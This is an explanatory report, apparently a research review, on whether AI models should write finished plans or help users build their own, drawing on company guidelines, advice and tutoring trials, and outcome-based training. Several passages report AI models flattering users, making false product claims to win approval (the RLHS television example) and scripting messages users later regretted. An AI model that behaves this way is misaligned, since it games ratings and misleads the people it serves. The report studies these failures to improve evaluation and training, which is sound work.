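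In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill discussed a harder case, in which someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them. He thought a bystander may hold them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. But if the harm is possible rather than certain, Mill thought the person should be warned and then left to decide. Hanna might not follow a finished plan, but that isn't certain, and the worst likely result is that she doesn't run. Mill's view would justify telling her about the risk but not much more.

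Declining to write Hanna a plan is milder than holding someone back on a bridge, since she can ask another assistant or buy a book. But that also makes declining rather pointless, because she would get a finished plan elsewhere, perhaps a worse one, and find this assistant annoying.

The best argument against supplying finished plans is that people can come to regret relying on an assistant. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), in which Anthropic describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, proposes that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. It is different if they have said that they want to improve their own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

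Hanna wants to run, and she has never said she wants to become good at planning. She would probably endorse getting one schedule from an assistant, but she might not endorse asking it every evening for a year whether to go out, especially if she lost confidence in her own judgment, as people who copied an AI's answers did in the experiment by Lee, Yin and colleagues.

The standard's weakness is that somebody has to guess what the user would endorse. An assistant that knows the research on ownership could easily conclude that everyone would, on reflection, prefer to write their own plan. It can avoid most of the guesswork by telling Hanna what it knows: "I can write the whole plan now. Some people find it easier to stick to a plan if they choose the days themselves, so tell me if you'd rather do that." Hanna can then make an informed decision herself. The assistant should say this only once,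 because a user who hears it with every request will reasonably find it nagging.

A record of earlier conversations can justify saying more. If Hanna asks for a new schedule in March after abandoning the ones from January and February, the assistant can mention that and ask what went wrong. This question draws on her own experience rather than on an average from an experiment with strangers. If she replies that she had the flu both times and just wants the schedule, the assistant should write it.

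### Compromises between a finished and a user-built plan

Answering one question before the assistant writes the plan takes the user little effort, but how much it helps depends on which question the assistant picks. Suppose Hanna would complete the same share of her planned runs on any free evening, and none on Wednesdays. A plan for Monday, Wednesday and Friday gives her two possible runs a week, and a plan that avoids Wednesday gives her three. Asking "Which days are you usually free?" would increase her running by half, which is more than enough for the finished plan to close the whole gap that Chi and colleagues measured. Asking why she wants to run might be more interesting but would probably not change the schedule.

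This example makes the question look more useful than it usually is, because here it happens to find the plan's one serious flaw. Often the first answer will reveal nothing important. But asking takes only a few seconds, so the question doesn't have to help very often to be worthwhile.

The assistant could also write a draft and leave the main choices open. Hanna would get the eight-week progression from walking to running, with blanks for the days, the place and her signal to start. This division of work makes sense because the assistant knows more about training and she knows more about her week. Filling in the blanks is more likely to make the plan fit her than to make it feel like her own. In an experiment by Draxler and colleagues, editing a postcard written by an AI didn't reliably increase people's sense of ownership.

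Hanna may also never fill in the blanks. A schedule without days is arguably worse than one with a wrong day, which she would at least notice. The assistant can fill the blanks provisionally and tell her which details it assumed: "I've assumed you're free on Monday, Wednesday and Saturday. You can change any of these, as long as you keep a day's rest between runs." Hanna then has a usable plan even if she never replies, and she knows which parts depend on a guess.

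The best compromise depends mainly on whether the user is likely to answer a question. The assistant can ask one first if the user has time to chat, but should give the complete draft with its assumptions marked if the user has sent a hurried message. Both compromises lose some of what a user-built plan offers. A person who agrees to Monday, Wednesday and Saturday without thinking hasn't really made a decision, and an assistant has no good way to force them to make one.

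### What developers tell their assistants to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both want their assistants to look beyond the literal request without overruling the user. Askell and colleagues reject both "naive instruction-following" and simply pleasing people. They ask Claude to consider the person's immediate wish, the deeper goal behind it, their unstated expectations, their right to make their own decisions, and their long-term wellbeing. Hanna wants a plan because she wants to run five kilometres, so a plan that looks good but doesn't get her running would satisfy only her immediate wish.

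Claude's constitution also warns against reading a request too liberally. A user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, and someone who asks for a running schedule probably doesn't want an interview about their motives. Claude should also avoid being condescending about people's ability to make informed decisions, asking needless clarifying questions in simple tasks it carries out for the user, and giving a watered-down version of the help without saying why. An assistant that deliberately leaves blanks in a plan should therefore say so.

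In its *Model Spec* (2025), the document that sets out its rules, OpenAI aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as this was safe and feasible. The company revised the document on 29 October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise good judgment where their instructions don't settle the matter. One of the five values in the new version is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

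*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the changes, quotes a passage that argues against reading that as an instruction to make Hanna write her own plan. In it, OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally, or aims for immediate approval, is least useful in situations the user didn't foresee. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to more information or more time to think, and to raise such points when appropriate. For example, the model can help someone who is about to send an angry email consider whether they will regret it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

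Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help a model with difficult cases. The angry email fits that description, since most people can see why someone might regret sending one. Hanna's request is harder because it isn't unwise, and the only concern is a modest average drop in follow-through. The passage most naturally means that the assistant may mention that drop and should then write the plan. Newsroom America describes the new guidance on agency as a default, so a user could presumably override it by writing "just give me the plan".

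OpenAI's 2025 statement is more restrictive about serious personal decisions. It describes the company's approach to personal challenges as "guiding—not deciding". If someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, OpenAI says ChatGPT shouldn't answer the question but should ask questions and help the person weigh the pros and cons. This is an exception to the principle that adults should get what they ask for. It is easier to defend for a break-up than for a running plan, because whether to break up depends almost entirely on the person's own feelings and on a relationship the assistant has heard about from one side, while knowledge about training applies to most beginners.

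In the same statement, OpenAI says it cares more about whether people leave "having done what you came for" than about time spent or clicks. That standard is clear enough for someone who wants a doctor's appointment. But Hanna may have done what she came for when she leaves with a schedule, or only when she has run five kilometres, and the two readings favour different kinds of help.

All these texts describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models don't always behave that way. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the update, notes OpenAI's admission that the models people use do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Askell and colleagues likewise acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals. Someone who asks for a plan today may therefore get a long finished schedule without being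 asked any questions, whichever company made the assistant.

### A short decision procedure

An assistant could decide how to help by going through five rules and stopping at the first that applies.

1. If the assistant can carry out the task itself, it does so, after confirming anything expensive or hard to undo.
2. If delay could cause harm, or the task is a one-off that requires knowledge the user lacks, it writes a finished plan.
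3. If the user wants to learn to plan, it starts from their own attempt, or from a worked example if they are a beginner.
4. If the user has asked for a finished plan and has no time or wish to discuss it, it writes one and marks its assumptions.
5. Otherwise, it asks the question whose answer would change the plan most, and leaves the personal choices to the user.

Suppose Hanna writes from the lift, "Going into a meeting. Just write me a running plan for after work." The assistant can't run for her, nothing is urgent in the sense of the second rule, and she hasn't asked to learn anything. The fourth rule applies, so the assistant gives her the eight-week programme and notes that it assumes she is free on Monday, Wednesday and Saturday. When she reads it that evening, she can see that Wednesday won't work and move that run to Thursday, which still leaves a rest day before and after it. If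 she had written from her kitchen table and asked for help with a plan, the assistant would have followed the fifth rule and had the longer conversation.

The translator writes, "My first tax return is due on Friday. What do I have to do, and in what order?" She has to gather her records and approve the return herself, but the deadline is close and she doesn't know the rules, so the assistant should write the complete list of steps. If it doesn't know which country she lives in, it should ask, because the steps depend on that. If it has access to her invoices, it can also add up her income. Whether she feels ownership of the plan hardly matters here, and she can decide after Friday whether to learn bookkeeping.

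Finally, a student writes, "I gave up on the revision timetable my brother made for me. Can you help me get better at planning? My exams are in six weeks." She has asked to improve a skill, so the third rule applies. The assistant asks her to sketch the coming week and say what went wrong with her brother's timetable. If she has never made a timetable and doesn't know where to start, the assistant shows her a complete week for a different student, explains why the difficult subjects come early in the day, and lets her write her own. If she writes back a month later to say that an exam has been moved to tomorrow and she needs to know which chapters to read, the assistant should list the chapters for her.

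## How can developers tell whether a conversation helped the user later?

After Hanna closes the app, the developer may have a record of the conversation and perhaps a thumbs up, but neither shows whether she went running. To learn which kind of help works, a developer has to randomly assign people to different kinds and check on them weeks later. The few studies that have done this with AI advice suggest that people readily act on it, but it doesn't always leave them better off.

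### Following advice and benefiting from it

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran one of these studies with 2,302 UK adults (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most participants chose a problem to do with health, work or relationships and discussed it with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. A control group talked to the same chatbot about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also received suggestions from it.

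The researchers also varied the chatbot's instructions. When it had information about the person, such as their age and their answers to questions about the problem, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. The gain was small, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 8 percentage points. The chatbot mostly got background information, so an assistant that asked Hanna which evenings she is free might achieve more. Telling the chatbot to give specific, actionable advice made no reliable difference, but this wasn't a strong test because the instruction only slightly increased how much advice it gave.

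These results suggest that people will act on advice they didn't come up with themselves. They also fit the suspicion that people act more readily on an AI's ideas when they bring it their own problem than when it sets goals for them, as in the experiment by Chi and colleagues. However, no group in the UK trial made its own plan, so people might have done even more with help making one. People who say they "followed the advice" may also have taken only one easy step out of many. The control group's 59.5% suggests that many people will say yes after any friendly conversation that includes advice.

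Following the advice didn't seem to do people much good. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on subjects such as mood, sleep and work into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04), so any average benefit was probably tiny.

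Within each group, people who had followed the advice reported better well-being than people who hadn't. This pattern was at least as strong among people who had talked about hobbies, so it may not mean that the advice helped. Someone whose life is going well may find it easier both to act on advice and to feel good.

The trial isn't conclusive about advice in general. Well-being is a very broad outcome for a 20-minute conversation, and good advice on a job application may not help someone sleep better. The researchers measured how people felt overall and whether the advice had made them feel better, not whether they were closer to solving the problem they had raised. If Hanna starts running three times a week, she has got what she wanted, even if her mood score doesn't change.

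### Profits and exam results

Business profits are closer to what a person asking for business advice wants. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial, begun in 2023, in which half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs got an assistant based on GPT-4 and the other half got a business training guide. The assistant answered each question with three to five suggestions. Over the next two months, the two groups did about equally well on a combined measure of revenue and profit.

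That average may combine opposite effects. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant made businesses that had been doing poorly perform nearly 10% worse, while those that had been doing well may have gained over 15%. Both groups of owners asked similar questions, got similar suggestions and were about equally likely to change something as a result. But owners of struggling businesses more often chose generic ideas, such as lowering prices or advertising more, while the others picked changes that suited their business, such as a new detergent for a car wash or another source of power during blackouts.

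GPT-4 is now a very old model, and a current assistant might give better suggestions. But the trial shows why developers should measure more than whether users act on the advice. Both kinds of owner would have looked like successes by that measure, although some were losing money by acting on the advice.

Two trials of AI tutors published in 2026 reached opposite results. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* describes a trial with 1,763 students at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Half of the 48 classrooms used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs on material their teachers had prepared. The tutor mostly responded with questions and gave a direct solution in only 2% of its messages. An outside organisation set the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used the tutor. Scores in the Gemini classrooms rose by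 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others (95% interval 0.03 to 0.49).

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026, Google DeepMind) equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. Students there often learn little in a year, so the gain is smaller than it sounds. Students who were already good at maths gained the most, much like the stronger businesses in Kenya. The trial tested the tutor together with preparation, pair work and class discussion, so it can't show how much the tutor's questions contributed.

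The other trial took place at a large public university in the US. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 students in total, would have a GPT-4o tutor on their course pages. When they compared sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, a difference that could more easily be due to chance. Students with access to the tutor also took part much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

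The tutor probably didn't cause all this. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it. If the loss of 0.29 standard deviations came entirely from those students, they would have had to lose an average of 0.29 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations each, which is like falling from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. More plausibly, instructors taught or graded differently once they had the tool, or the two groups of instructors differed by chance. Most of the instructors also left the tutor in a mode that gave answers directly, so the trial provides little evidence about tutors that ask questions.

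In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) found that students did better by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, mainly on supervised exams without AI, when instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes. Most of these instructors required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before getting an answer. The students' course evaluations were no better than before, so a developer who looked only at satisfaction would have missed the improvement.

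### Designing a trial for plans

None of these trials compared finished plans with user-built ones. A developer could make that comparison by recruiting people who want help with a plan of their own and randomly assigning them to groups like these.

| Group | Help | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Finished plan | The assistant writes the plan and marks its assumptions, and the user can ask for changes | Represents what most assistants do now |
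| User-built plan | The assistant asks for the user's attempt and comments on it | Shows whether building a plan helps more than receiving one |
| Written questions | The user answers similar questions on a form, without AI | Shows whether the assistant adds anything to thinking about the plan |
| Mixed | The assistant decides which kind of help to give | Shows whether fitting the help to the user beats treating everyone alike |

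The third group matters because, without one like it, the AI career coach that did no better than a questionnaire would have looked like a clear success. All groups should get the same reminders, so that calendar alerts can't explain any difference between them. Users will take longer to build their own plans, and the developer should record the extra time as a drawback instead of trying to remove it.

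People should state their goal before the computer assigns them to a group, so that the assistant can't influence what counts as success. They can also describe what poor, acceptable and good progress would look like. For Hanna, good progress after eight weeks might be running five kilometres without stopping, and acceptable progress might be running three. The translator with the tax return would describe progress differently, but developers could score both people on the same three-point scale.

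The trial should measure follow-through separately from progress. If Hanna makes all her runs but still can't manage two kilometres, her plan was probably bad. If the plan would have worked but she stopped after a week, the problem was follow-through. A developer who knows only that she failed can't tell whether to improve the assistant's knowledge of training or the way it involves her in planning.

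Where possible, developers should check what people say against records. Hanna's watch can show when she ran, and the tax office can confirm when it received the translator's return. Records can be incomplete because people forget to wear a watch, and those who send in their data may be unusually diligent. In the trial by Mehr and colleagues, only 12% of participants sent in their step counts. A developer could pay randomly chosen people in each group to share their records, then compare the records with what those people reported. This would show whether people who built their own plans exaggerate more. Whoever judges progress from the records shouldn't know which kind of help each person got.

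The follow-up has to last as long as the plan. Two weeks can show whether Hanna got started, but her eight-week programme needs a check at eight weeks and ideally another a few months later. Otis and colleagues surveyed business owners four times, which also made their estimates more precise because income varies so much from week to week. If someone wants to learn a skill, developers should test them without the assistant. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested students this way right after they had studied a topic and again a week later. Students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the first test, and the gain was still there on the second.

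### People who disappear and goals that people drop

Dropout can reverse a result. Suppose a developer assigns 1,000 people to each kind of plan. In the user-built group, 300 people get tired of the questions and never answer the follow-up, and 60% of the other 700 carry out their plan. In the finished-plan group, only 100 people don't answer, and 55% of the other 900 carry out theirs. User-built plans look better among the people who answered. But if nobody who dropped out carried out their plan, finished plans did better, with 495 out of 1,000 people carrying them out compared with 420 for user-built plans.

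The developer should therefore try to follow everyone, including people who quit halfway through making a plan, and report how the result changes under different assumptions about anyone still missing. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants, perhaps partly because they paid a higher hourly rate for the follow-up. Otis and colleagues accepted only people who had already completed three surveys, and 97% of them completed all four later ones, but people this reliable may also be unusually good at carrying out plans.

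Some people drop a goal for good reasons. Hanna might injure her knee, or find that she hates running and take up swimming with Aylin. Counting this as a failure would favour an assistant that pushes people to continue regardless of their reasons for stopping, while counting it as a success would favour one that talks people out of anything difficult.

Leaving these people out doesn't solve the problem either, because the kind of help may affect who drops their goal. Imagine that 60 of 100 people with user-built plans make good progress and 15 drop their goal for a good reason, while 55 of 100 people with finished plans make good progress and 25 drop their goal for a good reason. Excluding those who dropped their goal, the success rates are 60 ÷ 85, or 71%, for user-built plans and 55 ÷ 75, or 73%, for finished plans. The finished plans now look slightly better, although fewer people made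 good progress with them.

It seems best to include everyone in the main result and report separately how many people dropped their goal and why. People are good at finding respectable explanations for giving up, so someone who doesn't know which kind of help each person got can judge the reasons. The developer can also ask everyone whether they are glad about how they spent the time. Hanna's swimming would then count for something, though the main result would still show that she didn't learn to run.

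### How many people a trial needs

The number of participants depends mostly on how small a difference the developer wants to detect. Trials commonly aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the true difference is as large as assumed. With the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

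where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people who succeed in the two groups. Chi and colleagues found that 73% of people with their own goals and 47% of those with AI-written goals had acted on at least two of the three. To detect a gap that large, a trial needs only about 50 people per group:

7.85 × (0.73 × 0.27 + 0.47 × 0.53) ÷ 0.26² ≈ 52.

The gap between user-built and finished plans may be much smaller. If 60% of people carry out a user-built plan and 55% carry out a finished one, the trial needs about 1,530 people per group. The last column below shows how many people the developer has to recruit if 30% drop out, about the same proportion as in the experiment by Chi and colleagues.

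| Shares who succeed | Needed per group | To recruit per group with 30% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 73% and 47% | 52 | 74 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 550 |
| 60% and 55% | 1,530 | 2,190 |
| 60% and 58% | 9,490 | 13,560 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many people. Recruiting more people can make up for the precision lost when participants drop out, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises when different kinds of people leave each group.

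A five-point gap is worth detecting because a finished plan would have to be about 9% better than the user's own to make up for it (0.60 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.09). Two groups of 2,190 would be a large study for a university but a small one for a company with millions of users. The company's main difficulty would be getting honest answers eight weeks later from people who have stopped thinking about the conversation.

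A trial needs many more people to show who benefits. To test whether the gap is five points larger for beginners than for experienced users, the trial would need about four times as many participants, or some 6,100 per group before dropout, even if half of them were beginners. Trials that assign whole classes or coaching groups also need more people, because members of a group resemble each other. Google's trial had more than 1,700 students, but a rough calculation from its reported interval suggests that it was about as precise as a trial that randomly assigned 300 individual students.

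### Quicker measures

Developers change their assistants too often to wait eight weeks for every result, so they will also need measures they can take during or right after a conversation. For such a measure to be useful, changes to the assistant that raise it should also improve the later outcome. It isn't enough for the measure to predict which users will succeed.

User satisfaction doesn't reliably show whether a conversation helped later. In the trial by Li and colleagues, learning improved but satisfaction didn't. UMass Amherst describes a study in which students who could use AI were more satisfied with their course but did no better in exams. That study had only 57 students in two classes, so it could have missed a moderate effect on exam results.

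Questions about ownership are more relevant, but Chi and colleagues could attribute only about a third of the difference in action to ownership, and even that estimate was very uncertain. A developer could validate the questions by testing several versions of an assistant and checking whether the versions that raise ownership most also raise follow-through most. In a more direct experiment, the developer would give everyone the same kind of help, then truthfully tell half of them which parts of the plan came from their own answers. If being told this made people feel more ownership and also led more of them to run, the feeling itself would probably affect whether people act on their plans.

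An assistant could also raise ownership scores by flattering Hanna about her plan. Flattery might increase follow-through too. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow the chatbot's advice when it had flattered them more, though the flattery may not have been the cause.

Rubrics for plan quality are easy to apply, since a language model can check thousands of plans for a time, a place and a first step, but so far they have predicted behaviour poorly. In the experiment by Chi and colleagues, the AI-written goals scored far higher on the SMART criteria, yet people acted on fewer of them. A better rubric would also check whether the plan fits the person's week, which requires information from outside the plan. Developers could score plans at the start of a trial and see which criteria predict progress among equally motivated people. They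 could then correct one weakness, such as a cue that rarely occurs, in a random half of the plans that have it.

Another shortcut is to ask people with relevant experience which advice will help most in the long run. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked teachers, fitness coaches, counsellors and others to compare advice on self-discipline from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and popular Reddit comments. The judges preferred the AI advice, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. But nobody in the study used the advice, so their judgments are only predictions. Developers could easily check such judges by showing them the different kinds of help from a finished trial, without the results, and asking which worked better.

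*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants support human agency, defined as people's capacity to shape their own future through action. A language model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, 500 for each of six behaviours. The behaviours are asking clarifying questions when crucial information is missing, helping people learn without giving away the answer, leaving important decisions to the user, correcting misinformation, respecting the user's values and keeping appropriate social boundaries. Another model starts each reply at ten points and deducts some for each fault. For example, an assistant loses four points if it asks a question but doesn't ask about the most important missing information.

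The clarifying questions are the most relevant part for Hanna, because her late Wednesdays are the kind of missing fact an assistant should ask about. The 25 models, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged only 24% on this behaviour, but four of the newest scored between 62% and 81%. The scoring seems fairly sound, because when 468 people rated a sample of replies, the scoring model's ratings agreed better with their average than individual raters did with each other.

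A high score still doesn't show that anyone is better off. The benchmark covers only single replies, so an assistant can score well for asking a good question and then ignore the user's answer. It rewards a clarifying question even when the user, like Hanna in the lift, would rather have a plan with the assumptions marked. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some experienced users prefer this, and they warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. Some criteria also depend on what the assistant can do. A reply loses points for offering to check in with the user when the assistant can't, but the offer is useful if the assistant can send messages on its own.

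Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomised trials of the behaviours they measure. A trial should compare two sets of instructions for the same model, because a high-scoring model and a low-scoring one would differ in many other ways. One set would make the model ask for the most important missing fact before writing a plan. If the benchmark is a good proxy for later benefit, more users of the higher-scoring version should still be running after eight weeks.

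## How could assistants be trained on later outcomes instead of immediate approval?

A developer can learn from a trial which kind of help works, but the assistant changes only if the developer uses the result in training. Much of that training relies on ratings that people give right after reading a reply. These ratings probably favour finished plans, and good evidence shows that they can favour replies that leave people worse off. Researchers have proposed several ways to reward later outcomes instead, but nobody seems to have published a test in which an assistant learned from what its users did weeks after a conversation.

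### Why ratings could favour finished plans

Suppose Hanna asks an assistant to help her run three times a week after work, and a developer shows raters two possible replies. One is a complete eight-week schedule with runs on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The other asks which evenings she is usually free. The schedule looks expert and leaves nothing for her to work out, so 70 out of 100 raters choose it.

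The developer then fits a reward model, which gives every reply a score *r*. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

For a 70% preference, the schedule must score ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.85 points higher than the question. When the developer adjusts the assistant to earn higher scores, it will write more schedules and ask fewer questions. Hanna's late Wednesdays don't affect the scores, because the raters don't know about them and choose before her first run.

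Preference training may make assistants write finished plans more often, but this is an inference that nobody seems to have tested. The closest evidence comes from Chi and colleagues, whose human raters strongly preferred the AI's goals even though people acted on fewer of them. A reward model fitted to those raters' choices would have favoured the goals people acted on less. But developers can tell raters to reward good questions, and they also train on other signals. Some of the newer models that Sturgeon and colleagues tested were fairly good at asking for missing information, so any pressure towards finished plans can't be overwhelming.

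### When people prefer the less helpful reply

The evidence is more direct for advice about personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter users too much. Across 11 models, the AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done.

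People who talked to the agreeable chatbot felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. Across the experiments, people rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

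Most of these results concern intentions, but the researchers also looked at letters participants wrote to the other person. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the others. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants considered both kinds of AI equally objective. Raters may therefore not notice flattery, so asking them to mark it down may not help much.

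The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more conciliatory. In the live conversations, nobody checked who was at fault, and some participants may have had good reasons not to apologise. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* adds that the study covered only brief interactions.

OpenAI had a similar problem with a real product in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did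 well in automated evaluations, and users in a small test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive results.

OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, so the episode can't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. It does show that approval can mislead a company both as a reward in training and as a test of the finished model. OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. That would be an improvement, but Hanna could be satisfied with an assistant for months without running.

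In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it might lead people to believe false things, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

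They found that in 13,172 conversations where people risked acting against their values, the most common mechanism was "complete scripting", which is close to supplying a finished plan. The AI wrote something ready to use, often a message to a partner or relative, and the user seemed to use it unchanged.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. But ratings were far below average when the conversation showed that people had already acted on the AI's words in ways that didn't fit their values. Many of these people had sent a message the AI wrote, regretted it, and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

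People may rate the same kind of help very differently once they know how it turned out. The comparison exaggerates this, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret, and people who express regret naturally give poor ratings. Ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, so collecting ratings later doesn't help if the user never discovers the mistake.

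A bias in users' ratings also doesn't necessarily carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues had a reward model choose the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts that they had designed to invite disempowering answers. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but using it to choose left the rate of disempowering replies about the same. Most running schedules are also harmless by the researchers' definition, since following someone else's advice is only disempowering if it leads a person away from the facts or their own values.

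### Showing raters what happened next

If people rate replies differently once they know the outcome, a developer could show raters a simulated outcome before they decide. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They start from the benefit that a person gets after a conversation:

*U* = Σ *γ*ᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Here *s*ₜ is the person's situation at time *t*, *a*ₜ is what they do, and *r* is how good the result is for them. The discount factor *γ* can give later moments less weight. Someone who rates a reply immediately has to guess *U*, and the guess depends on what the assistant has just told them. An assistant can therefore raise its rating by giving better advice or by making the rater too optimistic. In hindsight simulation, a separate model simulates the consequences of the person's decision without relying on what the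 assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

The researchers tested the method on shopping advice, restaurant recommendations and help with choosing courses. For shopping, it works like this:

1. A simulated customer needs a television with 8K resolution, for example, and asks the assistant about three products before deciding whether to buy one.
2. A model simulates the result and reveals whether the chosen television really has 8K resolution.
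3. An evaluator sees two such episodes with their outcomes and picks the better one.
4. The developer trains the assistant on these choices, as in ordinary preference training.

A language model played both the customer and the evaluator, so no human provided the training feedback. When the evaluator judged the conversations without seeing the outcomes, satisfaction rose during training while the true benefit to the customer fell. In one example, an assistant trained this way told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The assistant trained with hindsight said none of them had it.

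Liang and colleagues then had 200 real people each shop with one of the two assistants. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
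| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have thought the two assistants equally good. But the researchers gave participants their requirements and showed them answers the assistants had generated in advance, and the outcome was a single fact from a product table. Whether Hanna runs for eight weeks is much harder to simulate. If the simulator assumes that people carry out every plan they accept, it will predict that she runs each Wednesday, and the finished schedule will again score higher. The developer would first need to collect real data on follow-through and build them into the simulator.

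### Rewards that arrive weeks later

Real follow-up reports avoid this problem. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Users who agreed would answer questions days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would use the answers for evaluation at first, and for training only after checking that they are valid. The paper reports no results for this proposal.

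An invented example shows how such a reward could reverse a ranking. The developer randomly assigns 200 people like Hanna to two groups of 100. One group gets the finished schedule. The other gets the question about free evenings, which leads to a plan they help build. After eight weeks, good progress earns one point, acceptable progress half a point, and poor progress nothing. Giving up halfway through planning counts as poor progress.

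| | Finished schedule | Question about free evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating right after the reply (1–5) | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| People with good progress | 25 | 40 |
| People with acceptable progress | 25 | 20 |
| People with poor progress | 50 | 40 |
| Delayed reward (average points) | 0.375 | 0.50 |

The immediate reward favours the schedule and the delayed reward favours the question. If the developer combines the two, the result depends on their weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ratings are 0.90 and 0.725, so the schedule leads by 0.175 on approval and trails by 0.125 on progress. The replies tie when the immediate rating has a weight *w* for which

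0.175 × *w* = 0.125 × (1 − *w*), which gives *w* ≈ 0.42.

Above that weight, the developer would still train the assistant to write schedules, despite having collected all the follow-up reports.

A single score after eight weeks doesn't show which part of the conversation helped. Anderson and colleagues suggest training a value model, which predicts the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. Suppose the model estimates Hanna's chance of success at 40% when she makes her request, and at 55% once she has mentioned her late Wednesdays and moved a run. The assistant's question that prompted this earns the increase, 0.15 points, while a long exchange about shoes that leaves the estimate at 55% earns nothing.

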